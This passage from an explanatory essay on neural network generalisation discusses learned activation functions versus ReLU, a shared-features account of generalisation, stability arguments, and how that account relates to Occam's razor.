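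ReLU was already close to the best activation function for classifying images. The search improved accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and hardly at all on two simpler datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU.

The results changed when the researchers used the same images for a regression task, in which the network had to output the class number as a single value. The table gives accuracy in per cent after rounding the output to the nearest class. It also includes the average over 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition. The researchers searched for one activation function to use on all 22 tasks.

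| Task | ReLU | Learned activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, as regression | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Clothing, as regression | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| House numbers, as regression | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, as regression | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Average of 22 algorithmic tasks | 19.9 | 61.5 |

In the regression tasks, more complex functions tended to be more accurate, but not in classification. This makes sense because the order of the classes is arbitrary. In CIFAR-10, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so the output has to change a lot between similar-looking images. Whether a bias towards smooth functions suits a problem can therefore depend on how people encode the labels.

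Teney and colleagues also tested networks on 16 tabular classification tasks. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and on some a simple function was best and ReLU did well. On images that paired a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, a ReLU network relied on the digit. An activation function chosen to make the network rely more on the photograph did so, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digit.

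A check on the clothing images suggests that little of the improvement comes from trying many activation functions and keeping the best. In networks with one hidden layer, ReLU reached 53.1 per cent, the average learned activation function 56.6 and the best 57.2. A more serious limitation is that all the networks were small and fully connected, so larger architectures may already compensate for the weaknesses of ReLU.

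These results are evidence against a universal preference for smooth functions, but not necessarily against a preference for short descriptions. Modular addition has a high total variation because its answer keeps jumping back to zero, yet a very short program can compute it. The activation function the search found for this task looked like a sine wave and made training about ten times as fast. A network with such units can easily express repeating patterns, so the rule is simple relative to that network. Teney and colleagues also found that networks with equally complex functions could differ in accuracy on the house numbers, so accuracy does not depend on complexity alone.

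They do not deny that the usual bias works well on average. They say it suits image classification because researchers tried many designs and kept those that did well on images. Researchers can choose a design this way without believing that the world is simple. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 held-out examples to choose the best of 100 million models, then with 99 per cent confidence its error on new data would exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. But trial and error can find a suitable bias only if one of the designs has it, and it does not explain why a network designed for images also works on tables of airline delays.

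### What the account based on shared features has to assume

The account based on shared features seems to need only the assumption that regularities common to the training examples recur in the test data. This is weaker than assuming that the world is simple, because a common regularity may be as complicated as the shape of a horse. But it might also seem to restate what needs explaining. Saying that what a network learned from the training images also holds for new ones does little to explain why it predicts well on the new ones.

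The no-free-lunch theorem helps show what the assumption adds. Suppose the four training examples in the first toy dataset had random labels. The common feature would still have a one in eight chance of agreeing with all four labels or disagreeing with all four. If it did, gradient descent would learn the feature as confidently as before, but would be right about the next example only half the time. With 100 examples, the chance of such a coincidence is one in $2^{99}$, so someone who had given the feature only a one in a million chance of being reliable should be almost certain after 100 agreements that it is.

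However, this calculation assumes that someone chose the feature before looking at the labels. A longer list of candidate features would only require more examples, as with classes of classifiers. But a network constructs its own features, and it could construct enough of them to fit 50,000 random labels. Counting the candidates therefore doesn't show that the features a network has learned will recur.

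Chatterjee and Zielinski's argument from stability avoids this problem because it depends on how little the model would change without any one training example, not on the number of candidates. On this argument, recurrence follows from how training works and the assumption that the training and test data come from the same source, so the account is more than a restatement. Researchers can also check one of its claims without test data, by measuring the coherence of the gradients on the training set. The argument remains informal, though.

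Stability explains why a widely shared feature is likely to recur, but not why the data contain one that the network can use. That remains a substantial assumption about both the data and the network. In modular addition, every example follows the same rule, but neither number predicts the answer by itself, so the examples' gradients may agree little early in training. A sine-like activation function may help by turning the rule into a feature that many examples support at once. This is only a possible explanation of Teney and colleagues' result, because they did not measure gradients.

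Defenders of Occam's razor need a similar assumption, that the functions a network favours match the regularities in the data. They add that those functions are simple by some measure and predict well because they are simple. The account based on shared features does not need this additional claim, but it does not explain why photographs contain features that ordinary networks learn easily. Plausible reasons include the statistics of natural images and researchers' long experience of choosing architectures.
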